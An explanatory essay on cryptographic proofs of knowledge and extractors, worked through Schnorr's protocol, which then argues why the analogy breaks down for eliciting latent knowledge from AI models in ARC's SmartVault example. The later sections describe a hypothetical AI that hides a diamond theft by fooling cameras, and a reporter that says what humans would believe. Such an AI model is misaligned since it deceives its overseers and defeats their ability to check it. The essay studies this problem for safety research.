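# Why definitions of knowledge by extraction need a checkable witness, and why claims about the world lack one

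## What is a proof of knowledge, and how does its extractor work?

In cryptography, a proof of knowledge is an exchange of messages in which one party convinces another that it knows a particular secret, such as the prime factors of a large number or the private key for a given public key. Cryptographers use these proofs in login schemes and larger protocols, so they needed a precise definition of what it means for a machine to know something. By their definition, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure with access to the machine can extract the secret from it. In the standard cases, anyone can then quickly check that the extracted secret is correct.

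People who study AI systems face a related problem. A model may hold information that its answers omit or contradict, so it would be useful to have a definition of "the model knows this" that doesn't depend on the model's own report. Some researchers want to borrow one from cryptography. But a claim such as "the diamond is still in the vault" has no quick check, and understanding how much this matters requires looking at the cryptographic definition in some detail.

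### Relations and witnesses

The number 8051 is composite, and 83 is one of its factors. Cryptographers describe such cases with a relation R, a fixed rule for which strings w are correct answers for a given input x. Here x is a whole number, and w is correct if it divides x and is neither 1 nor x. A correct w is called a witness for x, so 83 and 97 are witnesses for 8051, but 89 is not.

*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) calls R an NP relation if its witnesses are short (their length stays below some polynomial in the length of x) and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a given w is a witness for a given x. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual formal standard for efficiency, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The factoring relation meets both conditions, since a factor is never longer than the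 number it divides and a single division checks whether it is a factor. But if x is a six-hundred-digit product of two large primes, nobody has shown how to find either prime in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, even though checking a proposed factor still takes an instant.

Proving knowledge is useful because of this gap between finding and checking. Every whole number has a complete factorization, so a verifier would learn nothing from a proof that one exists. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987) used factoring as one example to argue that the proof should test whether the prover has the factorization. The verifier should therefore accept a prover who has it and reject one who doesn't, even when the number is the same.

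### From "can output it" to an extractor

The idea goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. In a short section labelled parenthetical, they imagined a machine that picks two primes at random, multiplies them, erases them and prints the product. They said that the machine knew the factorization if a second, efficient machine that had monitored the whole computation could now use the first one to compute the factors. The second machine may run the first one again, and may alter the contents of the first machine's tapes before doing so. They called this an informal definition and did not develop it further.

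Lindell's lecture slides, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge*, start from the idea that "a machine knows something if it can output it" and reach a formal definition by correcting attempts that fail. It isn't enough for some machine to output the witness, because for any composite number there exists a program that prints its factors, and this program need have nothing to do with the machine in question. The machine that outputs the witness, called the extractor, must therefore work through the prover, the party whose knowledge is at issue. An extractor with access to the prover could still have the answer built in, so Lindell requires one generic extractor for all inputs and all provers. Such an extractor cannot contain every answer, so unless the problem is easy enough to solve outright (as factoring 8051 is), what it outputs must come from the prover. Finally, to tie knowledge to behaviour,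 the extractor must succeed whenever the prover convinces the verifier, the party that asks the questions and accepts or rejects.

Bellare and Goldreich thought that earlier formalizations had misinterpreted "whenever" in the idea that an extractor should succeed whenever the prover can convince the verifier. Feige and colleagues required extraction only from provers that succeed with non-negligible probability, meaning at least some fixed inverse power of the input length n. Tompa and Woll (1987), in *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information*, allowed a fixed probability that the verifier accepts but the extractor fails, so their definition doesn't require extraction from a prover that convinces the verifier with half that probability.

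Cryptographers routinely ignore negligible probabilities, which shrink faster than every inverse power of n, so ignoring the remaining provers had seemed safe, but some of them succeed with probabilities that are not negligible. Bellare and Goldreich describe a prover that claims to know solutions to logical formulas and convinces the verifier with probability n^(-k), where n is the length of the formula and k the size of its longest clause. If every value of k occurs infinitely often, this sequence of probabilities is neither negligible nor non-negligible, and the older definitions demand too little of such a prover or nothing at all. That matters when a proof of knowledge is used inside another protocol. Suppose Alice sends Bob the solution to a formula only if he has convinced her that he already knows it. To show that she gives nothing away, a cryptographer has to run the extractor on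 Bob, and the older definitions do not guarantee an extractor that handles the whole sequence of formulas.

### The definition

Bellare and Goldreich removed the dividing line and let the extractor's running time depend on how convincing the prover is. Fix an efficient verifier and a relation R. For a given prover, let p(x) be the probability that the verifier accepts on input x. Let k(x) be the knowledge error, the probability with which the verifier may accept although the prover does not know a witness. The verifier is then a "knowledge verifier" for R with error k if it meets two conditions:

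- There is a prover that makes it accept every x that has a witness, with probability 1.
- There is a single extractor that works for every prover and every x that has a witness. If p(x) > k(x), the extractor, given x and access to the prover, outputs a witness for x in an expected number of steps of at most

  poly(|x|) / (p(x) − k(x)),

  where |x| is the length of x and poly is one fixed polynomial for all provers.

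The denominator accounts for differences between provers better than the old dividing line did. If a prover's chance of convincing the verifier is well above the knowledge error, the extractor finds the witness quickly. If that chance is barely above the error, extraction may take very long but must still succeed. At or below the error, "all bets are off", as Bellare and Goldreich later put it in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*.

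"Access to the prover" means that the extractor can choose a partial conversation, give it to the prover, and get back the prover's next message. Each such call counts as one step. The extractor does not see the prover's private input or coin tosses, because Bellare and Goldreich wanted to capture only the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates. They also put no limit on the prover's computing power.

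Because the extractor can choose the conversation, it can rewind the prover, taking it back to an earlier point and continuing from there with a different question. A real verifier cannot do this, which is how a protocol can keep the secret from the verifier even though the extractor gets it out.

### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

A protocol that Claus Schnorr designed for smart cards shows the whole mechanism with simple arithmetic. In this example, all multiplication is modulo 23 (each product is replaced by its remainder after division by 23), and g = 2. The powers of g repeat after 11 steps, so g has order 11 and exponents count modulo 11. The prover's secret is w = 7, and its public key is h = 2^7 mod 23 = 128 mod 23 = 13. The relation holds between h and w if 2^w = h mod 23. Here one could find w from h by trying all eleven exponents, but with numbers of realistic size nobody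 knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer.

*Schnorr's Protocol*, from the Security Protocols Open Repository, describes three messages. The prover picks a random r and sends the commitment a = g^r. The verifier answers with a random challenge c. The prover sends the response s = r + c × w, modulo 11, and the verifier accepts if g^s = a × h^c.

Suppose the prover picks r = 3, commits to 2^3 = 8, and receives the challenge 4. It responds with 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11. Working modulo 23, the verifier computes 2^9 = 6 and 8 × 13^4 = 6, and accepts because the two values match. It cannot solve the response for the secret 7 because it does not have r.

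One accepted conversation is weak evidence that the prover knows the secret. An impostor who doesn't know it can guess that the challenge will be 4, choose the response 5 in advance and work backwards to the commitment 12. If the challenge is 4, she passes, because 2^5 and 12 × 13^4 both equal 9 modulo 23. She fails on any other challenge, so her chance of passing is 1 in 11.

The extractor does better because it can rewind the prover to the moment just after it sent the commitment 8, and ask again with challenge 9. The prover still has r = 3, because its random choices stay the same across the two runs. According to Bellare and Goldreich, all earlier extractors relied on this arrangement. The new response is 3 + 9 × 7 = 66, which is 0 modulo 11.

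| | Commitment | Challenge | Response s | 2^s mod 23 | 8 × 13^c mod 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| After rewinding | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both responses contain the same r, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves 9 − 0 = (4 − 9) × w modulo 11. Since 4 − 9 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, w = 9 / 6. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 2, because 6 × 2 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. So w = 9 × 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

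The extractor can recover the exponent in this way from any prover that can answer two different challenges to one commitment. The impostor can answer only one, so the knowledge error of this toy version is 1/11. The time bound is also sensible. For a prover that can answer all eleven challenges, 1 / (p − k) is 1.1. For one that can answer only two, it is 11, which is about the effort of finding those two by trial. If 1/11 is too much risk, the verifier can require several rounds. Bellare and Goldreich proved that m rounds in sequence reduce the error to essentially k^m, so ten rounds leave the impostor about one chance in 26 billion.

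After the extractor prints 7, anyone can check the answer by computing 2^7 = 128 and subtracting 115 to get 13, the public key. They don't need to trust the prover or the extractor, or follow the argument about rewinding. If a bug had made the extractor print 6, the result would have been 18, which doesn't match the public key. This step is easy to overlook because it takes so little work, but the arguments over AI models depend on it.

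### The proposed transfer to AI

In the AI version, the model takes the role of the prover, and the extractor is a procedure that gets a claim out of the model. It either asks the model questions and processes the answers, or reads the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A common tool for the second method is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from the activations. To train one, a researcher needs statements for which she knows the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, independently of the model. She runs these statements through the model, records the activations, and fits the probe to separate the true statements from the false ones. Then she applies it to a new statement. The output, such as "the diamond is still in the vault: true", takes the place of the witness.

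Probing a neural network for knowledge resembles cryptographic extraction in many ways. Feige and colleagues noted that a machine may not be "aware" of what it knows in the cryptographic sense, because the secret may be in an inaccessible part of its code or may emerge only as a complicated function of values from many runs. People suspect something similar of neural networks. A probe has more access than Bellare and Goldreich allow their extractor, since it looks inside the prover. But Goldwasser and colleagues had started from a machine that monitors the other machine's computation state by state, which is close to what a probe does.

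The analogy fails at the last step, checking the output. The researcher can compare the probe's output with the ground truth for the statements in her training set, but for the diamond she may have nothing to check it against, as a public key would allow. AI researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in such a case eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

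## What does the efficient check contribute, and is it strictly needed?

An NP relation defines in advance which strings are correct answers for an input, and it has a fast procedure for recognizing them. A relation can have the first property without the second, but the two are easy to confuse because factoring and the exponent in Schnorr's protocol have both.

Hex is a board game for two players that works on a board of any size and never ends in a draw. In a position x, a move w is a witness if the player who makes it can then force a win. Every legal move either is a witness or isn't, whatever the players think, but nobody knows an efficient way to check this on large boards. The obvious method is to follow every possible line of play after the move to the end of the game, and the number of lines grows very quickly with the size of the board.

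Bellare and Goldreich's definition of knowledge requires an extractor to output a string from a particular set, so it needs a relation to determine which strings are in that set. The set doesn't depend on the prover, so a prover that consistently gives 89 as a factor of 8051 is still wrong. The fast checking procedure is used later, when an extractor has printed a string and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

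### Throwing out wrong answers

An extractor only has to succeed with provers whose chance p of convincing the verifier exceeds the knowledge error k. With any other prover it may output anything, and someone running it on an unfamiliar prover often can't tell whether the guarantee applies. They could estimate p by running the verifier with the prover many times, but if p is very close to k, this would take an enormous number of trials.

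The impostor in the Schnorr example, whose chance of passing is exactly the knowledge error, shows how an extractor without the check can output a wrong witness. Suppose the extractor takes the response 5 that she prepared for the challenge 4, then rewinds her and asks for a response to the challenge 9. She makes up the number 2. The usual subtraction gives 5 − 2 = (4 − 9) × w modulo 11, so w = 6. The error isn't apparent from the number 6 alone, but 2^6 is 18 modulo 23 and the public key is 13, so an extractor that checks its result before printing it will print nothing.

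Bellare and Goldreich discuss NP relations in their later note on probabilistic and deterministic provers. For these relations, they observe, one may assume that the extractor outputs either a witness or ⊥, a symbol for halting without output, for every input and prover. An extractor gains this property if it checks its result as a last step and outputs ⊥ when the check fails. The check takes little time, and successful runs still succeed because every witness passes.

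The check also helps with inputs that have no witness, such as a prime number in the factoring relation. The 1992 definition sets no requirement for them. Bellare and Goldreich left them out because in some applications, such as a login scheme, everyone agrees beforehand that the input has a witness. For other cases they offer a stronger condition, under which the extractor must also output ⊥ within the same time bound if no witness exists. They prove that for NP relations, any proof of knowledge can meet this condition if it is also sound, meaning that provers usually fail to convince the verifier when there is no witness.

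The proof runs the old extractor alongside an exhaustive search through all possible witnesses. If the old extractor prints a string first, the new one checks it and outputs the string if it is a valid witness, or ⊥ if it isn't. If the search finishes first without finding a witness, the new extractor outputs ⊥. The search takes exponential time, but the time bound can allow for this because it grows as a prover's chance of passing shrinks. The verifier can repeat the protocol until that chance is exponentially small on inputs with no witness.

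### Repeating until something passes

Suppose an extractor outputs a witness in one run out of ten and a wrong string in the other nine, with fresh random choices each time. Someone who can check the strings can run the extractor until one passes, which takes ten runs on average. The probability that 44 runs all fail is 0.9^44, just under 1%. Without a check, she would have 44 strings after 44 runs and couldn't tell which four or so were right.

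She might choose the string that occurs most often. This works if the input has a single witness and the wrong strings scatter over a huge range, because the witness will occur about four times and hardly any other string will occur twice. But if a systematic fault produces the same wrong string in six runs out of ten, that string will occur about 26 times and she will choose it, and adding more runs will only make this more certain.

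A yes-or-no claim is especially awkward because it has only one wrong answer, so every run that errs gives the same answer. If an extractor is right about the diamond in six runs out of ten, a vote over many runs is almost sure to be right, but if it is right in only four, the vote is almost sure to be wrong. The researcher can't tell which case she is in without already knowing the right answer.

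With a check, repetition can make failure extremely rare. *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* studies extractors with a strict polynomial limit on their running time, whereas the 1992 definition limits only the average. Goldreich notes that if an efficient algorithm can decide the relation, repeating such an extractor can reduce its failure probability from 1 − 1/poly(n), where it nearly always fails, to 2^(−poly(n)) while keeping the running time polynomial. For example, if an extractor succeeds in one run out of 100, the probability that it fails 7,000 times in a row is less than 2^(−100).

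Repetition also connects two versions of the definition in Bellare and Goldreich's 1992 paper. In the main version, the extractor always succeeds eventually but may take very long. In the alternative, the extractor has only expected polynomial time, and it must output a witness with probability at least p − k and otherwise output ⊥. Proposition 6.1 of the paper states that the two versions are equivalent.

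One half of the proof uses the procedure from the example, which runs an extractor of the quick kind until it outputs something other than ⊥. This takes at most 1 / (p − k) runs on average.

The other half turns a slow extractor that always succeeds into a fast one that sometimes outputs ⊥. When the knowledge error is zero, the new extractor first runs the verifier once with the prover. If the verifier rejects, the new extractor outputs ⊥, and otherwise it runs the slow extractor. The verifier accepts with probability p, and the slow extractor then takes about poly(|x|) / p steps, so the average running time is polynomial.

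This no longer works if the knowledge error is positive and p barely exceeds it, because the slow extractor then starts too often for the time it takes. Bellare and Goldreich instead run the slow extractor with a time limit that doubles each round. After each unsuccessful round, the new extractor tosses a coin to decide whether to give up. Each round has twice the time limit of the one before but takes place at most half as often, so each adds at most a fixed amount to the expected time.

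The proposition doesn't mention an efficient check. But the alternative version requires the extractor to output ⊥ when it fails, never a wrong string. Otherwise, running it until it outputs something other than ⊥ could produce a wrong string. For an NP relation, the extractor can easily meet this requirement by checking each string before outputting it. For other relations, it has to recognize its failures in some other way.

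### Provers that make random choices

The third use of the check is more technical. The 1992 definition covers provers that toss coins, while Goldreich's textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* defines proofs of knowledge only for deterministic provers. Cryptographers can usually extend a result from deterministic parties to probabilistic ones easily, by fixing the coin tosses in advance and applying the result to the deterministic party that remains. Bellare and Goldreich explain in their note that this method can fail badly for proofs of knowledge. They say they seem to have overlooked the problem in 1992, when they proved one of their examples only for deterministic provers.

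Suppose that half of the possible coin tosses produce a prover that always convinces the verifier, and the other half produce one that convinces it with probability 2^(−n). Overall, the prover succeeds slightly more than half the time, so the definition requires extraction in expected polynomial time. But an extractor that fixes the coins at random gets the second kind of prover half the time and may spend about 2^n steps on it. If it does, the average for n = 100 is more than 10^29 steps.

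The remedy is to stop an attempt that takes too long and start again with new coin tosses. In the example, half the attempts on average use the good version of the prover. In general nobody knows how long to wait, so Bellare and Goldreich run many processes side by side, each with twice the time limit of the one before. As soon as any process prints a string, the procedure stops and outputs that string.

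That last step is safe only if no process ever prints a wrong string. For some coin tosses, the resulting deterministic prover may succeed with probability at or below the knowledge error. An ordinary extractor may then print a wrong string, perhaps long before another process finds the witness. Theorem 3 of the note, which bridges the gap, therefore assumes an extractor that never outputs a wrong answer, for any input and any prover. If R is an NP relation, the check guarantees this, because each process can test its string and discard a wrong one. For other relations, Bellare and Goldreich leave open whether the theorem holds without the assumption.

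### What a prover for a PSPACE problem knows

Even so, Bellare and Goldreich's definition does not require an efficient check. They call knowledge of an NP witness the most natural and important case, but the definition covers every relation whose witnesses are short, whether or not anyone can recognize them efficiently. They use this generality in an example based on a proof system by the cryptographer Adi Shamir.

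Shamir's system concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in Hex. Shamir showed that a sufficiently powerful prover can convince an efficient verifier that the answer to such a problem is yes. Bellare and Goldreich concluded that this prover knows the midpoint of a computation.

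A machine that solves the problem and accepts the input x may run for exponentially many steps, but because its memory is limited, a short string can record its entire state at any moment. The witness for x is the machine's state halfway through the run. That state is well defined, but there is no known way to check a proposed state quickly, and the obvious method is to run the machine. If a fast check existed, every PSPACE problem would have short, quickly checkable witnesses for its yes answers, and PSPACE would equal NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

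To extract this witness, one uses the structure of Shamir's protocol, which restates the problem as a logical formula. The values of the formula's first variables encode the halfway state. A tiny formula of the same kind asserts that there are values of a and b such that, for both values of c, "a and (b or c)" is true. The protocol turns this into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "And" becomes multiplication, and "or" becomes addition.
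- "There is a value" becomes a sum over the values 0 and 1.
- "For both values" becomes a product over 0 and 1.

The formula is true if the resulting number isn't zero. (The real protocol calculates modulo a large prime.) Here the product over c is ab × a(b + 1), and summing this over b gives 2a². The prover sends the polynomial 2a², which is 0 for a = 0 and 2 for a = 1, so the extractor sets a = 1. With a = 1, the next polynomial is b(b + 1), which is 0 for b = 0 and 2 for b = 1, so the extractor sets b = 1 and has the witness a = 1, b = 1.

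This simple method works if the prover always convinces the verifier. A less reliable prover might send correct polynomials after most random numbers but wrong ones after the special values 0 and 1. The extractor then sends random numbers instead and reconstructs what it needs by interpolation, much as two points determine a straight line. To do this, it must identify which of the prover's polynomials are correct. It tests them by continuing the proof to the end, since a prover that has sent a wrong polynomial will very probably fail the verifier's checks.

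So the extractor can test the halfway state, but only while the prover keeps answering. There is no known quick way to confirm that state without the prover, whereas anyone can confirm the exponent 7 in the Schnorr example with one calculation.

### A check that requires a secret

Some relations also have a fast check that only the holder of a secret can carry out. They come from work on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Such a function f is extractable if, from any program that outputs a value y of f, an extractor can efficiently find an input that f maps to y. The program sends only one message, so the extractor has no conversation to rewind and works from the program's code instead.

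In the slides *Extractable Functions*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues start from a simple function f that takes two n-bit strings, i and s. If i isn't all zeros, f stretches s into 2n random-looking bits. If i is all zeros, f runs s as a program and outputs the 2n bits it prints. This makes extraction easy. Given a program of at most n bits that prints y, the extractor outputs n zeros followed by the program's code, and f maps this input to y.

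Without such a program, inverting f remains hard. The output depends only on s and on whether i is all zeros, so f has at most 2 × 2^n different outputs. That is a tiny fraction of the 2^(2n) strings of 2n bits, so a truly random string is almost never an output of f. An algorithm that could invert f could therefore distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which the generator is designed to prevent.

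Running an arbitrary program s may take too long, so Bitansky and colleagues replace the run with a short proof of what s would print. If anyone can verify this proof, the result is an extractable one-way function in the ordinary sense. They also consider proofs that can be verified only with secret information. The extractor must then find a string x' that stands in a given relation to y, and checking this relation requires the private input x that produced y. In *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (2014), they use their functions to build zero-knowledge protocols with only two or three messages, secure against verifiers with limited side information.

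An extractor that doesn't have x can't test its own output in this setting. The researchers can still use it inside a larger protocol because they proved it succeeds with every program in the class they consider. They accepted the private check so that they could rely on weaker assumptions, but this may no longer be necessary. According to Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth, standard assumptions are now also enough for the publicly verifiable proofs, and so for ordinary extractable functions.

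### Quantum witnesses

If the witness is a quantum state, anyone with a quantum computer can run the check, but the measurement involved may alter the state. Two groups together worked out a definition for this case and published it separately: Broadbent and Grilo (2019), in *QMA-hardness of Consistency of Local Density Matrices with Applications to Quantum Zero-Knowledge*, and Coladangelo, Vidick and Zhang (2019), in *Non-interactive zero-knowledge arguments for QMA, with preprocessing*.

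An efficient quantum circuit tests the state and accepts it with some probability, so the relation needs a threshold. A state counts as a witness for x if the circuit accepts it with at least the threshold probability. The researchers call an extracted state's acceptance probability its "quality". One test returns only "accept" or "reject", so it doesn't reveal the quality, and under quantum mechanics an unknown state can't be copied to test it again.

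Repetition can fail even if the witness is an ordinary string and only the prover is quantum. The extractor makes a final measurement to read out the witness, and this could disturb the prover's internal state, in which case a second attempt would face a different prover. Both papers say that, for this reason, nobody knew whether one could repeat the extraction for quantum provers in general. They still define knowledge, by requiring the extractor to succeed with at least an inverse polynomial probability. Coladangelo and colleagues also have their extractor for quantum witnesses set a flag that shows whether it succeeded.

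Broadbent and Grilo built an extractor that never tests the witness state itself. In their protocol, the prover encrypts the state with random bits, sends it, and commits to the bits. The verifier picks one of m challenges, and the prover reveals the bits for the part of the state that corresponds to that challenge. The verifier then decrypts and measures that part.

The extractor gives the prover each of the m challenges in turn. Each time, it checks that the revealed bits match the commitment, copies them, and runs the prover backwards to undo the step. Once it has all the bits, it decrypts the whole state. If the prover has a small probability δ of failing to convince the verifier, the extractor succeeds with probability at least 1 − m²δ, and the state has quality at least 1 − δ − m²δ. With ten challenges and a prover that fails once in 10,000 conversations, both figures are about 99%.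 The checks cover only ordinary bits, and the assurance about the quantum state comes from the mathematical proof.

For some quantum states, even the conversation with the verifier has to damage the witness. In *Classical proofs of quantum knowledge*, Vidick and Zhang (2020) showed that if a prover can convince a verifier that sends and receives only ordinary bits, and can keep its state intact, then an adversary with unlimited computing power can clone the state. A prover whose state no such adversary can clone must therefore damage it to convince the verifier.

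### What an unchecked extractor would need

In each of these cases there is a proof that the extractor works, given exact rules for the protocol, the relation and the prover. The proof makes up for the lack of a simple check on the individual output. A researcher who trains a probe on a neural network has no such proof, and the probe's success on her training set is only some evidence that it will be right about similar statements. She also can't rerun the probe on the question of where the diamond is until an answer passes a check. She can still define the model as knowing where the diamond is if a suitable extractor outputs the correct answer, but she can't tell from the output whether her probe is such an extractor.

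## Why does a claim about the world have no such check?

The diamond in the vault comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and actuators, working together in such complicated ways, that the owner can't operate it herself, so an AI system operates it for her.

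The main part of this system is a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the system carries out those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video will get a high rating.

Nothing in this procedure refers to the diamond itself. Actions that stop a robber lead to a good video, but so do actions that replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture of the room. The owner can understand some simple plans step by step, but plans that defeat skilled robbers may be far too complicated for that, so she has to judge them by the video.

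The predictor seems to know more than the video shows. If it correctly predicts what a hacked camera will record, its computation must represent the hacking somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, which serves as the extractor. The reporter is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

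### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering with the sensors is clumsy. People answer questions about these cases, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about cases that people can't follow.

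To see what else it might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. Its variables might represent what is at each point in space. The people who answer the questions have their own Bayes net, in which a single variable gives the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

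One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond, finds which human option covers that point, and answers accordingly. Another, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In the easy cases, people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They differ only when people cannot detect a theft, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

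Harder training cases help only up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. A human operator hacks the camera through one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that all is well. If the operator supplies the correct answers, a reporter that imitates the observer will be marked wrong on this case. A reporter that searches for all hundred weaknesses will get every such case right, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

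### Two worlds and one recording

In world A, the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera works. In world B, a robber has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the room with the diamond still there. Suppose the two recordings are identical in every pixel. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of entries to a contest for solutions, uses a similar pair of worlds to show how the two reporters differ. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while the direct translator gives a different answer in each.

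The example also limits what any checker can do, whether it is a person, a program or another AI system:

1. The checker receives the claim "the diamond is in the vault" and the sensor data, and it accepts or rejects the claim.
2. The claim and the data are the same in both worlds, so the checker receives the same input.
3. On the same input, a deterministic checker gives the same verdict. One that tosses coins accepts with the same probability.
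4. The claim is true in world A and false in world B, so the checker accepts the false claim exactly as often as the true one.

None of these steps limits the checker's running time, so a faster computer would not help.

Real tampering often leaves traces. Suppose that the edge of the screen is visible in 30% of thefts, and that in the other 70% the recordings follow the same probabilities as in world A. How well a checker can do now depends on the statistical distance between the two distributions of recordings. Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, define this distance, which they call variation distance, as

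½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all possible recordings y, and P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of y in the two worlds. Here, recordings with a visible edge have total probability 0 in world A and 0.3 in world B. The clean ones have total probability 1 in A and 0.7 in B. The distance is therefore half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. If some recordings in world A also happened to look as if they showed an edge, it would be smaller.

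The statistical distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of recordings. A deterministic checker accepts one set of recordings and rejects the rest, so its acceptance rates in the two worlds differ by at most this distance. A checker that tosses coins averages over several such sets, which can't increase the difference. A checker that accepts 99% of recordings from world A must therefore accept at least 69% of those from world B. The best checker rejects exactly the recordings with a visible edge, and it still accepts the claim after 70% of thefts.

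Such a checker may accept every clean recording and still be right most of the time. If thieves rob one vault in a thousand, about seven in ten thousand vaults with a clean recording have lost their diamond. But the error rate is low because theft is rare, and the owners of those vaults get no warning. In the Schnorr example, the test exposes a wrong exponent regardless of how many people lie about theirs.

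The 30% isn't constant either, because the system chooses its actions by how good their predicted videos look. Among plans that end with the diamond gone, one that shows the edge of the screen in 1% of cases will tend to score better than one that shows it in 30%. The search can therefore lead to tampering that is hard to see, even if nobody designed the system to deceive.

More sensors give the checker more data, which can increase the statistical distance but never reduce it. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are a good precaution, but they don't want to depend on them because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

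### Missing information and missing computing power

Goldreich and Petrank give an example in which Alice sends Bob the prime factors of a number they both have. According to information theory, Bob has learned nothing, because the number determines its factors. But he can now do things he couldn't do before, such as extracting square roots modulo that number. By contrast, if Alice tells the vault's owner that the diamond is gone, the owner learns a fact that her recording doesn't determine, so she could not have computed it from the recording in any amount of time.

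The analogy with an NP relation therefore fails even with unlimited time for the check. If the input x is the recording, no fixed rule gives the correct answer about the diamond, because for the same x the answer is "yes" in world A and "no" in world B. If x is the complete physical state of the vault, a simple rule exists, but nobody has that x. In Hex, the position determines the winning moves, and the only obstacle is the time needed to find them.

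Cryptographers also study distributions that are far apart but that no efficient test can distinguish. The generator behind the extractable functions of Bitansky and colleagues stretches n bits into 2n random-looking bits. The statistical distance between its outputs and truly random strings is close to 1, because only a tiny fraction of all strings are possible outputs. An efficient checker can't tell the two apart, but one with unlimited time could list every possible output and check whether a given string is on the list. Unlimited time doesn't help if the recordings from worlds A and B have the same distribution.

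Cryptographers usually require a check before they start. *Minimum disclosure proofs of knowledge* (1988) begins with information that is "verifiable", meaning that an efficient procedure can certify it as valid. The prover then convinces someone that she has the information without helping that person find it. The owner of the vault can't begin this way, because she has no procedure for certifying the answer, even if the model's output leaves nothing out.

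The SmartVault is a less clear-cut case than the two worlds. The people who judge the video can also see the action sequence, which may differ between a plan that protects the diamond and one that hides a theft. If it does, the data differ, so the argument doesn't rule out a checker that understands what the actions do. The owner lacks a good enough model of the vault to do this check.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a drone sends its camera images and laser measurements to a human. The human sees the same data as the drone's AI but can't interpret the laser points, so the AI is better at judging the shapes of nearby objects. A person could overcome this kind of disadvantage with study, experiments and computing power. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be feasible, because training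 a model that predicts well may take much less computation than training one that can also explain its predictions. So people may have to judge claims about the vault without the understanding they need, even when an expert could judge them from the same data.

### Reading the activations instead

A natural reply is that the checker should examine the predictor's activations. If the predictor has inferred that the robber will put up a screen, its activations should differ between worlds A and B, even if the recordings are the same.

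This is true only if the predictor's inputs differ too. A network without randomness has the same activations for the same input, so if the predictor receives only the identical footage, examining its activations won't help. In the SmartVault, though, the predictor also receives the action sequence. If it has learned what the actions will do, its activations may contain the information that the recording lacks.

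To use this information, the checker has to know which activations mean that the diamond is gone. Perhaps the diamond is safe whenever the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's network are equal. Someone who compares many runs might notice that the two variables are sometimes equal, but be unable to tell whether that means the diamond is safe, means it was stolen, or has nothing to do with the diamond. A rule for reading the variables would be the direct translator, which the reporter was supposed to provide. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the 2021 report, names this mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

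Many people have tried to find a training method that favours the direct translator even when no one can check its answers. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its contest and awarded 32 prizes. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the observations are the same.

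But a bad reporter's answers can vary too. Suppose a person who sees the recording would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe. A reporter could treat the activations as a source of random digits and answer "gone" for one internal state in ten. Its answers would vary with the activations and match the person's uncertainty, but they would be unrelated to where the diamond is.

Another entry considers a series of robberies in which the screen goes up faster each time, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. At the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, although the tenth robbery is almost the same as the ninth. The direct translator's answers hardly change, so one could penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has changed only slightly. However, the predictor may store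 its view of the world in a form where a small change can greatly alter the meaning. If it keeps a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but reverses its meaning, and the direct translator's answers will then jump as well.

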